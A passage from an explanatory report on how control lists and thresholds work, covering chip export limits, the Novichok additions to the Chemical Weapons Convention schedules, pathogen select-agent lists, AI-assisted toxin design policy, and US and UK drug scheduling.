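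People will give up more to avoid a larger notch. Suppose each additional 100 points of processing score adds $200 to what customers will pay for a chip, and needing a licence costs the maker $3,000 per chip in delays and lost sales. A maker planning a chip with a score of 5,800 could reduce the score to just under 4,800, losing $2,000 of the chip's value but saving $3,000. The same change would be profitable for any chip planned between 4,800 and 6,300, so makers would redesign these chips to score just below the line. If the licence cost only $500, they would do this only for designs up to 5,050.

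Such crowding isn't always bad. A company that dilutes a poison until it falls into a milder category has made a safer product, which is what regulators want. Under the GHS formula for mixtures, harmless water containing 10% of an ingredient with an LD50 of 5 mg/kg is treated as having an LD50 of 50 mg/kg, which moves it from Category 1 to Category 2. With the A800, by contrast, Nvidia cut something the rule measured but preserved most of what worried officials.

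The damage from a notch therefore depends on how closely the metric tracks harm and how freely people can adjust it. Nobody can change the lethal dose of a pure chemical. A hospital can choose a weaker radiation source, but it needs enough radiation to treat its patients. Chip designers can adjust speed, area, memory and connections almost independently, so they can exploit whichever feature the rule omits.

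Regulators can respond by measuring more features, as the United States did in 2023. This closes particular gaps, but it complicates the rule and gives designers new thresholds to work around. Regulators can also keep the right to control a product that falls within the published limits, as officials did with Nvidia's H20 chip. This discourages companies from designing products just inside the limits, but they lose much of the certainty that makes a numerical threshold attractive. Nvidia had followed the published limits and still lost sales when the government decided to control the H20.

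Smaller jumps in duties between tiers reduce the incentive to stay just below a threshold. The lower chip tier worked partly this way, since its main duty was to give notice. The IAEA's categories of radioactive sources also help to spread out duties. Under the agency's legally non-binding code of conduct, countries should record Category 1 and 2 sources in a national register and give notice before exporting them. Each country decides whether to register Category 3 sources.

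### Listing too much or too little

Even with a good metric, regulators still have to choose a threshold. Controlling a harmless item and missing a dangerous one are rarely equally bad. If they were, regulators would control anything more likely than not to be dangerous.

Suppose an item has probability p of being dangerous. Let H be the harm that controlling it would prevent if it is dangerous, and B the burden of controlling it if it is harmless. Control is worthwhile when the expected harm prevented, pH, exceeds the expected needless burden, (1 − p)B, which happens when p is greater than B/(B + H). If the harm is 99 times the burden, officials should control any item with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

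A warning label imposes only a small burden (B), so the GHS can reasonably cover even fairly mild poisons. But identifying those poisons takes testing, and the United Nations discourages animal tests at Category 5 doses unless the results are very likely to help protect people. For a category that adds only a mild warning, the burden of sorting chemicals accurately may outweigh the benefit.

The computer limits show how B and H can change while the machine stays the same. As ordinary computers approached the limit, more harmless sales needed a licence, so B rose. As other countries learned to build the same machines, an American refusal prevented less, so H fell. Both changes were reasons to raise the limit. In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected the new limit to reduce the number of licence applications.

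People disagree more about the threshold for chips. Supporters of a low threshold stress that a government can't recall a chip after export and that chips just below the line are useful in large numbers. Supporters of a higher one reply that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research and give Chinese manufacturers a protected market. Both effects are real, but their sizes depend on how quickly Chinese manufacturers would catch up anyway, which nobody can observe directly. A formula can't settle that disagreement, but it shows that the two sides disagree more about H and B than about any particular chip's performance.

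## How did the chemical weapons and pathogen lists deal with new agents?

A list of names covers a new poison or virus only after somebody adds it, whereas officials can raise a numerical limit when computers get faster. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention stayed the same from 1997, when the treaty took effect, until 2020. States then added the Novichoks, nerve agents that Western governments had known about for more than twenty years.

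### Why states left the Novichoks off the list

The Soviet Union developed the Novichoks in a secret programme during the Cold War, though Russia denies ever having researched or made them. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew of the agents by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations. These governments feared that naming the agents would expose their intelligence sources and alert other countries to a new kind of weapon.

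In the late 2000s Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published what he said were the agents' structures. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011, but nobody could verify the claims. Kelle reports in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that publications disagreed about the structures and that none had reliable data on toxicity, treatment, protection or detection. This was still true in early 2018.

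Koblentz, quoted in Law in Action's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*, says governments also feared that listing the agents might open a "Pandora's box". They might then have to regulate the ingredients too, which could burden the chemical industry and help enemies work out how to make the weapons.

These were serious reasons, but secrecy also had drawbacks. States need evidence of toxicity and weapons history to apply the treaty's listing criteria, and the governments that had such evidence did not share it. Doctors and inspectors outside those governments also had little information to help them prepare. Nobody can measure whether secrecy slowed the spread of the agents enough to justify these drawbacks.

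### From Salisbury to a proposal

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. At Britain's request the OPCW sent a team to collect samples, and independent laboratories confirmed British scientists' identification of the chemical. On 30 June the same chemical poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury, who had found it in a discarded perfume bottle. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

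At an OPCW meeting on 4 April 2018, Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the schedules. Two weeks later Russia suggested that the OPCW's Director-General draft a change. According to Kelle, the countries calling for changes did not fully understand that the procedure begins only when a member state makes a formal proposal. No state made one until October, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia submitted its own proposal six weeks later.

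### The simplified procedure in Article XV

Article XV of the Convention makes the schedules easier to change than the treaty itself. An ordinary amendment fails if a single member state votes against it, and it takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. But the schedules are in an annex, and states can make technical changes to an annex by a simplified procedure.

A member state sends its proposal to the Director-General, who evaluates it. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, then recommends that the membership accept or reject it. If no state objects within 90 days, the recommendation becomes final. If a state objects, the conference of all member states decides at its next session, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it. States don't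 have to ratify the change, although some may need to update their national laws.

OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) is the decision on the joint proposal, and OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) is the decision on the Russian one. The two proposals went through the same steps:

| Step | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
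| Submission | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council | Recommended it on 14 January 2019 | Declined to recommend it on 25 February 2019 |
| Objection | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Decision by all members | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019, after changes |
| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

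Russia's proposal had five parts, and the Council split over the fifth, a group of chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks. The OPCW's staff concluded that these chemicals did not meet the guidelines for Schedule 1. The guidelines are vague, but in this case they were specific enough to give states a reason to refuse to list the chemicals.

Russia then asked to merge the two proposals. The sponsors of the joint proposal declined, and in September Russia dropped the fifth part. Two months later the conference approved both proposals together, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). The Director-General noted that this was the annex's first update, according to Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

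Under this procedure, a single objection can delay a change but can't block it. Without Russia's objection, the joint proposal could have been in force by about October 2019, so the objection accounted for roughly eight of the 27 months between the Salisbury attack and the new listing.

The case was also easier than most because OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks, so no industry had a reason to defend them. Each side got something it wanted. The joint proposal covered agents from the Soviet programme, while Russia's added two families of carbamates, nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. A chemical with large commercial uses would probably have met more resistance.

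### How one entry covers billions of chemicals

The change added four entries to Schedule 1. Two define large families of Novichoks, one lists a single Novichok, and one covers the two families of carbamates.

A family definition describes the part of a molecule that all members share and the range of variations allowed around it. In each large Novichok family, the shared core has four places where the attached group can vary. Kelle counts 880 options for each of two places. The other two are interchangeable and have 879 options each, which makes 386,760 different pairs. The number of possible chemicals is therefore

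880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 300 billion.

This leaves out ring-shaped groups and salts, which the definition also covers. With those included, the number of chemicals covered has no theoretical limit. Russia's original entries for the same two families covered seven chemicals in total.

Russia objected that such a wide definition might include chemicals of fairly low toxicity. It probably does, since only a tiny fraction of them have ever been made or tested. But controlling a harmless chemical does little harm if nobody wants to use it. A narrow definition has a more serious drawback, because a small change to a listed molecule can put it outside the entry. A wide definition would be harder to justify for a family with many useful members, which is a problem for class-wide drug bans.

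A wide definition may also ease the old worry about secrecy, because governments could control the whole group without publishing which of its members worked best as weapons. The joint proposal gave one example for each family, and Kelle found that neither example had appeared in earlier public writing about Novichoks. The schedules also don't use the word "Novichok".

But a family is harder to look up than a name. Chemists can compare a molecule with the family's definition, but many of the people who apply the lists are not chemists. Companies and officials often identify substances by their number in the standard chemical registry, and the joint proposal's two examples had no known number when the OPCW adopted it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing "Novichok" nerve agents under control* describes a proposal for a searchable database that customs officers and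 companies could use to check whether a chemical belongs to a controlled family. No single tool did this at the time.

Family definitions can also overlap. Some of the newly listed Novichoks already matched a broad family of precursors in Schedule 2. Under the treaty, any chemical that fits both entries belongs in Schedule 1.

### An unlisted Novichok

In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. Germany asked the OPCW for help, and the OPCW's analysis found a nerve agent that was not in any schedule. The agent's structure combined features of two of the new entries, one of which covers a single Novichok.

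Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April that this entry was too narrow. They wanted states to replace it with a definition covering a family of agents, as states had done for the other Novichoks, and to add more families of Novichoks and carbamates. The Navalny case supports their argument, though a wider definition would not necessarily have prevented the attack. It would have made the agent subject to declaration and inspection, but these work only if the holder is honest or inspectors know where to look.

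Kelle concludes more broadly that no list of chemicals can ever be complete. He still considers the schedules useful for verification, but he wants states to reaffirm that the treaty's ban extends beyond the listed chemicals and beyond wars between states.

### What the catch-all rule did and did not do

Using a Novichok as a weapon was illegal even before the agents were listed, because the treaty's general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical. Britain could therefore accuse Russia in March 2018 of breaking the treaty, and listing the agents later did not change the legal status of the attack.

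The catch-all rule did not provide routine oversight. Before June 2020 a state could hold small amounts of most Novichoks for permitted research without declaring them. The declaration thresholds were 1 tonne a year for the agents that counted as Schedule 2 precursors and 30 tonnes for the rest, which are very large amounts for a nerve agent.

The listing brought the agents under Schedule 1's duties, but the treaty did not specify how states should apply those duties to existing laboratories after a change to the list. The OPCW's staff had to work this out from rules written for other situations. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gave states until 2 October 2020 to declare existing facilities that planned to continue the work in 2021. States did not have to declare activities before 7 June 2020.

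Costanzi and Koblentz point out that, because of this starting date, a state did not have to declare a laboratory it had dismantled before the change took effect. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish a research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet weapons scientists, the Novichoks were first developed. Its official explanation was that it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. A period of notice is fair to laboratories that need to prepare for new duties, but it also gives time to anyone who wants to remove something before it has to be declared.

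Listing also helped investigators. In 2021 and 2022, the OPCW added verified measurements of some of the new chemicals to the reference database that its laboratories use to identify samples. Before the Salisbury attack, there was almost no public data to compare a sample with.

Neither the catch-all rule nor the new entries settled who was responsible for poisoning Navalny. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia to clarify four points. Russia sent a long set of documents, which Kelle says did not address them. When he wrote in 2022, no state had requested a challenge inspection, and he doubted that one would establish who was responsible.

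### When a pathogen's name is not enough

A chemist can check whether a compound matches an entry by determining its structure. A pathogen's name is less exact, because organisms of the same species differ in their genes, and scientists can modify those genes or combine parts from different species. The National Research Council compares a species to a "cloud" of related sequences that share one name, with no clear edge.

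The question became urgent as companies began making DNA to order. US rules can control the complete genome of a select agent even if nobody has made a living organism from it, so a company needs to recognise the genome from its sequence alone. In 2006 a federal advisory board asked for a study of whether regulators could replace the list of names with a system based on the dangers predicted from a sequence.

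In 2010, the National Research Council committee judged that existing technology could classify new sequences but could not predict which ones would produce a dangerous organism. To classify a sequence is to decide whether it is similar enough to a known agent to have the same name and legal status. Prediction would also have to work for sequences that resemble nothing known.

It gave two main reasons for rejecting prediction. First, whether an organism causes disease depends on how its genes interact with each other, with the host's body and with the environment, and scientists were far from being able to calculate this. Second, even a perfect biological prediction would not show whether an organism was a select agent, because officials also consider history, economics and policy. For example, epidemic typhus stayed on the list partly because of its pathogen's past as a weapon, which cannot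 be determined from the pathogen's genes.

Sequencing makes the boundary of an entry clear, but officials still have to choose where to set it by deciding on what the committee called content and distance. Content is how many of an agent's parts must be present before a sequence counts as the agent rather than a fragment. Distance is how closely each part must resemble the original. Allowing too little distance may exclude natural variants, while allowing too much may include harmless relatives and vaccine strains.

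The committee applied the distinction to three kinds of new organism:

| New organism | Committee's view in 2010 | What regulators would need |
|---|---|---|
| A modified version of a listed agent | Feasible | Classification of the whole sequence |
| A combination of parts from known organisms | Possible, but hard to make work | Classification of each part |
| An organism designed from entirely new sequences | Improbable | Prediction, which was not available |

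A list based on known agents can't cover organisms designed from scratch, and the committee thought it shouldn't be extended to them. Other laws already forbid making biological weapons, and the committee considered good laboratory safety and medical preparedness the best defence against an unknown pathogen, natural or artificial.

### Yellow flags

Some genes are not select agents but cause concern because they could make another organism more dangerous. The committee suggested a "yellow flag" system for these genes. Biologists would keep a central database of sequences and add experimental evidence about what each one does. Reviewers would assess the evidence and flag any sequence that needed extra care.

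A yellow flag would be advisory, so officials could update the database faster than the select-agent list. The database would help well-meaning researchers avoid accidents and make it harder for others to work unnoticed. But a public catalogue of worrying genes could give ideas to someone planning an attack. The committee considered this risk limited, because the database would contain only published knowledge.

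It did not recommend adopting either system because it had not studied their costs or effects on research. It recommended only that officials clearly define which sequences each name on the list covers and consider classification as a way to do this.

The committee was much more worried about prediction, because anyone who can predict what makes a pathogen dangerous can use the same knowledge to design one. It therefore opposed a special research programme to improve the select-agent rules through prediction. It preferred to wait for general advances in biology, which it thought might take decades or more than a century.

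### Weakened strains and chimeras

US regulators already make some distinctions within a species. A laboratory can ask them to exclude a weakened strain of a select agent, with evidence that the strain poses no severe threat. If they agree, the select-agent rules don't apply to work with that strain. The strain becomes regulated again if anyone restores or increases its ability to cause disease.

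These exclusions let officials relax the rules for vaccine and research strains without de-listing the species. They are useful because strains of the same species can differ greatly in hazard. In the scoring exercise by Pillai and colleagues, for example, a weakened anthrax strain scored less than half as much as most Tier 1 agents. But each strain needs its own evidence and decision, and the laboratory that wants the exclusion must gather the evidence.

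Officials can also list a hybrid of a listed agent and an unlisted one. The original SARS virus is a select agent, but the virus that causes COVID-19 is not. In November 2021, CDC listed chimeras of the two, which are made by deliberately adding genetic material for the older virus's disease-causing properties to the newer virus. This let officials control the chimeras without placing all COVID-19 research under the select-agent rules.

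Whether the entry covers a virus depends partly on how that virus came to exist, which is unusual for a list of organisms. The entry took effect the day CDC published it, and CDC took public comments afterward. A national regulator acting alone can add an agent far faster than the members of a treaty can, but the affected laboratories have less chance to object beforehand.

The chimera entry fits the committee's expectation that new pathogens would consist mostly of known parts. Officials could describe the hybrid in terms of two viruses that scientists had already studied. They would have found it much harder to write an entry for a pathogen without known relatives.

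### Chemicals and proteins designed with AI

Computer models can now propose toxic chemicals that no chemist has made. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its Scientific Advisory Board, discusses an experiment in which a drug-discovery model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic. Some resembled known chemical weapons. The experiment showed how quickly a model can produce candidates, but a predicted poison may turn out to be weak, unstable or impossible to make.

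One family definition can cover billions of chemicals, so a control list can handle a very large number of candidates. Molecules that don't belong to any listed family are a greater problem. The OPCW's group warns that thousands of chemicals related to known agents might be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls.

It also proposes using AI to find such chemicals before anyone misuses them. One of its 16 recommendations is that the OPCW explore models that map chemicals similar to known agents and predict their toxicity, stability and ease of detection. States might then be able to prepare tests, or even new list entries, before an attack instead of two years after one.

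Such a map would raise the same dilemma that kept the Novichoks secret. Publishing a list of promising but unknown poisons would help attackers as well as defenders, but if the OPCW kept the list to itself, companies and customs officers could not use it. Wide family definitions partly avoid this problem because they don't have to identify the most dangerous members.

Another weakness is that the predictions are uncertain. Costanzi and Koblentz note that computer studies disagreed with Mirzayanov's figures even for the Novichoks, which he described as extremely toxic. States might reasonably use an uncertain prediction to decide which chemicals to study first, but it is a weaker basis for putting a chemical in the strictest tier, particularly one that might have a peaceful use.

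None of the group's recommendations would add a chemical to the schedules. The group wants OPCW to keep track of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, make them aware of the treaty, and identify signs of misuse that national authorities can look for. It also discusses checking users' identities and using filters to block requests for prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals.

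The 2010 distinction between classification and prediction also applies to these filters. A filter for scheduled chemicals classifies a request by comparing it with the list, but a filter for hazardous chemicals that aren't on the list has to predict toxicity. The second kind will make more mistakes, some of which will block legitimate research.

The 2010 assessment is out of date on protein design. The committee wrote that efforts to design new proteins had produced only a few modest successes, but scientists now do it routinely with AI. A protein with no close natural relative may not resemble any sequence on a list, so regulators can't rely on classification alone to recognise it. Designing a working protein is still much simpler than designing a pathogen, which has to reproduce, survive a host's immune system and spread.

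The OPCW group also draws on a 2025 proposal by Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues for "red-flag" tests of AI models used in biology. Developers would test whether a model could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, and add safeguards if it could. The group thinks similar tests may suit AI tools for chemistry. Regulators would then assess the model's abilities, which they can test before release, as well as the chemicals or proteins it might later produce.

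## What did drug law learn from a stream of new substances?

States changed the chemical weapons schedules once in the treaty's first 23 years, but drug regulators face new substances every month. The European Union's drugs agency runs an early-warning system through which member countries report drugs new to the European market. They reported about 100 in 2014, the peak year, and 47 in 2024. The agency was monitoring more than 1,000 by the end of 2024, according to its *European Drug Report 2025*. Many of them imitate cannabis, stimulants or opioids (painkillers that act like morphine), and makers often choose a molecule because it isn't on any control list.

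### The five US schedules

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, with the strictest duties in Schedule I. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to Control; Standards and Schedules* (2018), a drug's schedule depends on its potential for abuse, whether it has an accepted medical use, and its safety. Below Schedule I, the measure of safety is how dependent users become on the drug.

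| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Safety or dependence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety under medical supervision | Heroin |
| II | High | Yes | May cause severe dependence | Fentanyl |
| III | Less than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Ketamine |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited dependence compared with III | Diazepam |
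| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited dependence compared with IV | Some codeine cough medicines |

The United States puts LSD in Schedule I and fentanyl in the less strict Schedule II, even though LSD very rarely kills anyone and fentanyl is 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. Fentanyl is in the lower tier because surgeons use it every day, while LSD has no accepted medical use in the country. Phosgene, which is also deadly, is kept out of the top tier of the chemical schedules because it too has a legitimate use.

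The tests for the five schedules also leave out drugs with a moderate potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Schedule I requires a high potential for abuse, and Schedules II to V all require an accepted medical use. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has treated Schedule I as the only schedule open to a drug without an accepted medical use.

Before officials schedule a drug by the ordinary procedure, they must consider eight factors: its potential for abuse, its effects on the body, the state of scientific knowledge about it, the history and pattern of its abuse, how widespread and serious that abuse is, the risk to public health, the risk of dependence, and whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on the list. The Act gives the factors no weights. The health department evaluates the science, and the DEA makes the final decision. In *Separation of Drug Scheduling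 Powers*, Marks explains that Congress divided the work because it wanted both medical and police expertise, and argues that agencies and courts have since misallocated the authority.

In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how officials apply these rules. The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026), from an outlet that opposes looser cannabis rules, quotes GAO's main findings. Neither DEA nor the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which does the health department's evaluations, has written procedures for its staff. FDA has never defined "potential for abuse", and its officials said they use "professional judgment" instead.

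The auditors also found that in all 84 cases where DEA had published a final decision, it matched the health department's advice. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026), the Justice Department considers the advice binding until DEA opens a formal rulemaking, and DEA owes it "significant deference" after that. The agencies would therefore tend to agree even if the advice were inconsistent from one drug to the next, so their agreement is weak evidence that the criteria are clear.

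### Do the tiers follow harm?

Britain sorts illegal drugs into Classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. *Drug Harms in the UK* (David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips, 2010) tested whether a drug's class matches the harm it causes. Nutt had chaired the government's advisory council on drugs until ministers dismissed him in 2009 for criticising their policy.

At a one-day meeting, specialists scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to the user, such as death, dependence and loss of relationships, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime, injury and economic cost. On each criterion, the most harmful drug got 100 points and the others got scores in proportion. The group then weighted the scores and added them, as Pillai and colleagues later did for pathogens.

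| Drug | Overall harm (0–100) | UK legal class in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 72 | Not controlled |
| Heroin | 55 | A |
| Crack cocaine | 54 | A |
| Tobacco | 26 | Not controlled |
| Cannabis | 20 | B |
| Benzodiazepines (such as diazepam) | 15 | C |
| Ecstasy | 9 | A |
| LSD | 7 | A |

The correlation between harm and legal class was 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Only large changes to the weights shifted the ranking much. Nutt and Phillips repeated the exercise in 2015 with experts from across the European Union and got almost identical scores, though similar results were likely because the method and two of the leaders were the same.

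The ranking is less useful for deciding which tier a drug belongs in, because some of its criteria measure harm to each user and others grow with the number of users. Alcohol ranks first partly because so many people drink it. Suppose one drug seriously harms 1% of its 10 million users, and another seriously harms half of its 20,000 users. The first harms 100,000 people and the second 10,000, but anyone choosing between them would be far safer with the first.

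The number of users also depends on the law. Heroin would probably do much more total harm if supermarkets sold it, so its score already reflects any harm the ban prevents. In *Basing Drug Scheduling Decisions on Scientific Ranking of Harmfulness* (2011), Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and Carolyn Coulson argue, partly for this reason, that governments can't derive the right schedule directly from a ranking of harm. Nutt and his co-authors acknowledged that legal status affects the scores and that they had left out benefits. Their study is still good evidence that the British classes don't rank drugs by harm, but it can't show that ecstasy would belong in Class C, because that depends on how a change of class would affect its use.

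### Five ways to control a new drug

The Nutt study dealt with familiar drugs, for which the specialists had decades of experience. With a new one, officials have to act on very little evidence or wait for more. Governments have tried five main approaches:

| Approach | Example | What brings a drug under control |
|---|---|---|
| Listing one by one | Ordinary procedure of the US Controlled Substances Act | Officials evaluate the drug and name it |
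| Temporary emergency listing | A 1984 addition to the same Act | Officials find an imminent hazard |
| Analogue rule | US analogue law of 1986 | A court finds it substantially similar to a listed drug |
| Family definition | US HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 | Its structure fits a description in the law |
| Blanket ban with exemptions | UK Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 | It affects the mind and no exemption covers it |

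**Listing drugs one by one** gives the most certainty and burdens research least, because it controls only drugs that officials have evaluated and named. But it is slow. Bureaucracy Times reports that DEA waited three years for a recommendation after requesting an evaluation of xylazine, an animal sedative that dealers mix into street opioids. FDA officials told the auditors that xylazine was hard to evaluate partly because it didn't closely resemble any scheduled drug and they had no definition of abuse potential to use instead.

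Diazepam-type sedatives took as long. DEA requested evaluations of five of them in March 2022 and published a notice about them in the Federal Register in March 2026. In the meantime, it had to use its emergency power.

**Emergency listing** lets officials control a drug first and evaluate it later. Congress created the power in 1984, according to a Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court. DEA must find that listing is necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety" and give 30 days' notice. It considers only three of the eight factors: patterns of abuse, the scale of abuse and the risk to public health. The order lasts two years, and DEA can extend it by one year if a permanent listing is under way.

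Temporary control can take effect in less than eight weeks. On 1 July 2026, DEA announced that it would list 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH), a chemical found in the kratom plant, and three related substances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026). Shops had to stop selling the three related substances by 25 August, the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development reports. The plan for 7-OH drew more debate, and officials extended the comment period until September. That plan includes a threshold that keeps kratom products with only a little 7-OH off the list.

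Officials can use the emergency power only to put a drug in Schedule I, the strictest tier. They therefore have to choose that tier when they know least about the drug, and its restrictions make it harder for scientists to learn more. A power to place a drug temporarily in a middle tier would avoid this, but the middle tiers all require an accepted medical use, which a new street drug rarely has.

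**Analogue rules** can cover a new drug without officials having to list it. Under the US law, a drug counts as an analogue if its structure is substantially similar to that of a Schedule I or II drug, and if its effect is also substantially similar or the seller claims that it is. Most courts require both the similar structure and the similar or claimed effect. The law treats an analogue as a Schedule I drug if it is intended for people to consume. Sellers used to print "not for human consumption" on the packet, so Congress added in 2018 that such a label is not enough by itself to escape the rule. Courts can also consider how the seller advertised the product and whether the price makes sense for its supposed use, such as bath salts.

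The analogue rule covers a new molecule on its first day on the market, but it leaves the law uncertain because chemists have no agreed measure of "substantially similar". In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado threw out charges over one drug after government chemists had disagreed about whether it was an analogue. A conviction doesn't put the drug on the schedules, so the next prosecutor has to call experts and prove the similarity again. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also show the seller knew either that the law controlled the drug or what features made it an analogue. This requirement protects people who make an honest mistake, but it makes each case harder to prove.

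### The fentanyl family

**Family definitions** replace the vague test of similarity with a description that a chemist can check, as countries did for the Novichok nerve agents. The main American example began as an emergency listing, when DEA (2017) announced that it would put "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I as a class. The order took effect in February 2018 and covered any substance that differed from fentanyl in the ways it described.

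FDA officials told the auditors that the fentanyl class could contain nearly 24 million chemicals, depending on which changes count. Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026) reports that the health department would have had to evaluate each one to make the listing permanent by the ordinary route. DEA asked it to begin in April 2019, and the first evaluations arrived in July 2020. Between 2020 and 2025, DEA took action on 208 substances of all kinds, or about 35 a year, a rate at which 24 million chemicals would take nearly 700,000 years.

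Congress instead extended the temporary order ten times by 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*. In July 2025 the HALT Fentanyl Act made the class's scheduling permanent. Congress could do this without a scientific evaluation because the Controlled Substances Act's tests for scheduling don't apply to laws Congress passes.

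GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) reports that police and customs encounters with substances covered by the class-wide order fell by about 90%, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. The order may have kept some dangerous variants off the market, but the drop may also have had other causes. China, where many of the chemicals came from, banned fentanyl drugs as a class in May 2019, and traffickers were already turning to ordinary fentanyl. Deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 74,000 in 2022, according to CDC. Most of these deaths involved fentanyl itself, which had been on the schedules for decades, so no list of variants could have prevented them.

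A class this large is bound to include some harmless chemicals. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* points out that the effects and medical value of many of them are unknown. Research groups warned GAO that courts might convict people over substances that later turned out to have little potential for abuse. Controlling a harmless chemical is a more serious problem here than it was for the Novichoks, because trafficking 100 grams carries a sentence of at least ten years.

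Researchers also feared that the controls would hinder their work, since a relative of fentanyl might prove to be a safer painkiller or a treatment for overdoses. Congress partly addressed this concern in the 2025 law by letting one registration cover a study at several sites. The law didn't create a simpler way to move a harmless relative of fentanyl to a less strict schedule.

### The British blanket ban

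**A blanket ban** reverses the usual arrangement by listing what people may sell. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since May 2016, covers any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, tobacco and nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines, and drugs that other laws already control. Selling a covered substance for people to consume is punishable by up to seven years in prison. Possessing one for personal use is not a crime, except in prisons and similar institutions.

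*Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (Home Office, 2018) found that the open trade in new psychoactive substances almost vanished. In the Act's first six months, 31 specialist shops closed and 332 other shops stopped selling the drugs. The share of people aged 16 to 24 in England and Wales who had used one in the past year fell from 2.6% to 1.2%.

The results were worse for the heaviest users. Sales moved from shops to street dealers, and use continued among homeless people and prisoners. The survey behind the 2.6% and 1.2% figures misses both groups because it covers only private households. It also shows only a change over time, and without a similar country that kept its shops open, nobody can tell how much of the fall the Act caused and how much came from a change in fashion. The shops closed so quickly, though, that a large effect on casual buyers is plausible.

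In 2017 two prosecutions under the blanket ban for selling nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed because the gas is also a medicine and medicines are exempt. The Court of Appeal later ruled that canisters sold for recreation didn't qualify for the exemption. Such disputes are likely under any blanket ban, because when a law covers everything by default, people argue about what is exempt instead of what is listed.

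The Act exempts approved scientific research, so a laboratory can study an unlisted drug more easily than one in Schedule I. On paper, the blanket ban restricts research less than the American family definition does, even though it covers many more substances. This is because the British law targets sellers, while Schedule I also restricts everyone who possesses or studies the drug.

### Did producers move on?

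Wider definitions achieve less than they seem to if makers respond to a ban on one family of drugs by switching to another. The main test case is the nitazenes, opioids that Swiss chemists developed as painkillers in the 1950s. No company sold them as medicines, and some are stronger than fentanyl. The current wave began in Europe and America in 2019, soon after the American and Chinese bans on the fentanyl family. The European drugs agency reports that six of the seven new opioids found in 2023 were nitazenes, as were all seven found in 2024.

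The timing fits substitution, and makers who sell by post had an obvious reason to drop a banned family of drugs. The harm has been severe in some countries. The same agency's figures link nitazenes to 48% of overdose deaths in Estonia in 2023 and 28% in Latvia. The Office for National Statistics (2025) counted 195 deaths involving nitazenes among those registered in England and Wales in 2024, up from 52 the year before.

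The fentanyl bans may not have caused these deaths. The American and Chinese bans came only 15 months apart, so their effects can't be separated. Very potent drugs appeal to smugglers under any law because a small parcel holds many doses. The Taliban banned opium growing in Afghanistan in 2022, and the prospect of less heroin may have led European dealers to look for drugs to replace or strengthen it. In the United States, illegal fentanyl remained far more common than nitazenes, which is hard to explain if bans on its chemical relatives were the main influence on which drugs were sold.

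Part of the increase may also come from better testing. Laboratories find a new drug only if they test for it, and forensic laboratories told GAO in 2026 that they lacked the staff and time to keep up. Early nitazene deaths were probably recorded as heroin deaths, so the actual total may have been higher, and the rise less steep, than the records show.

Selling nitazenes in Britain was illegal throughout this period because the blanket ban covered them. The government named several in 2024 and added a family definition in January 2025, which brought heavier penalties and made possession a crime. A gap in the law therefore doesn't explain the British deaths. They suggest that complete legal coverage does little by itself against a drug that can be posted in an envelope and that buyers often take unknowingly.

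### Moving cannabis down

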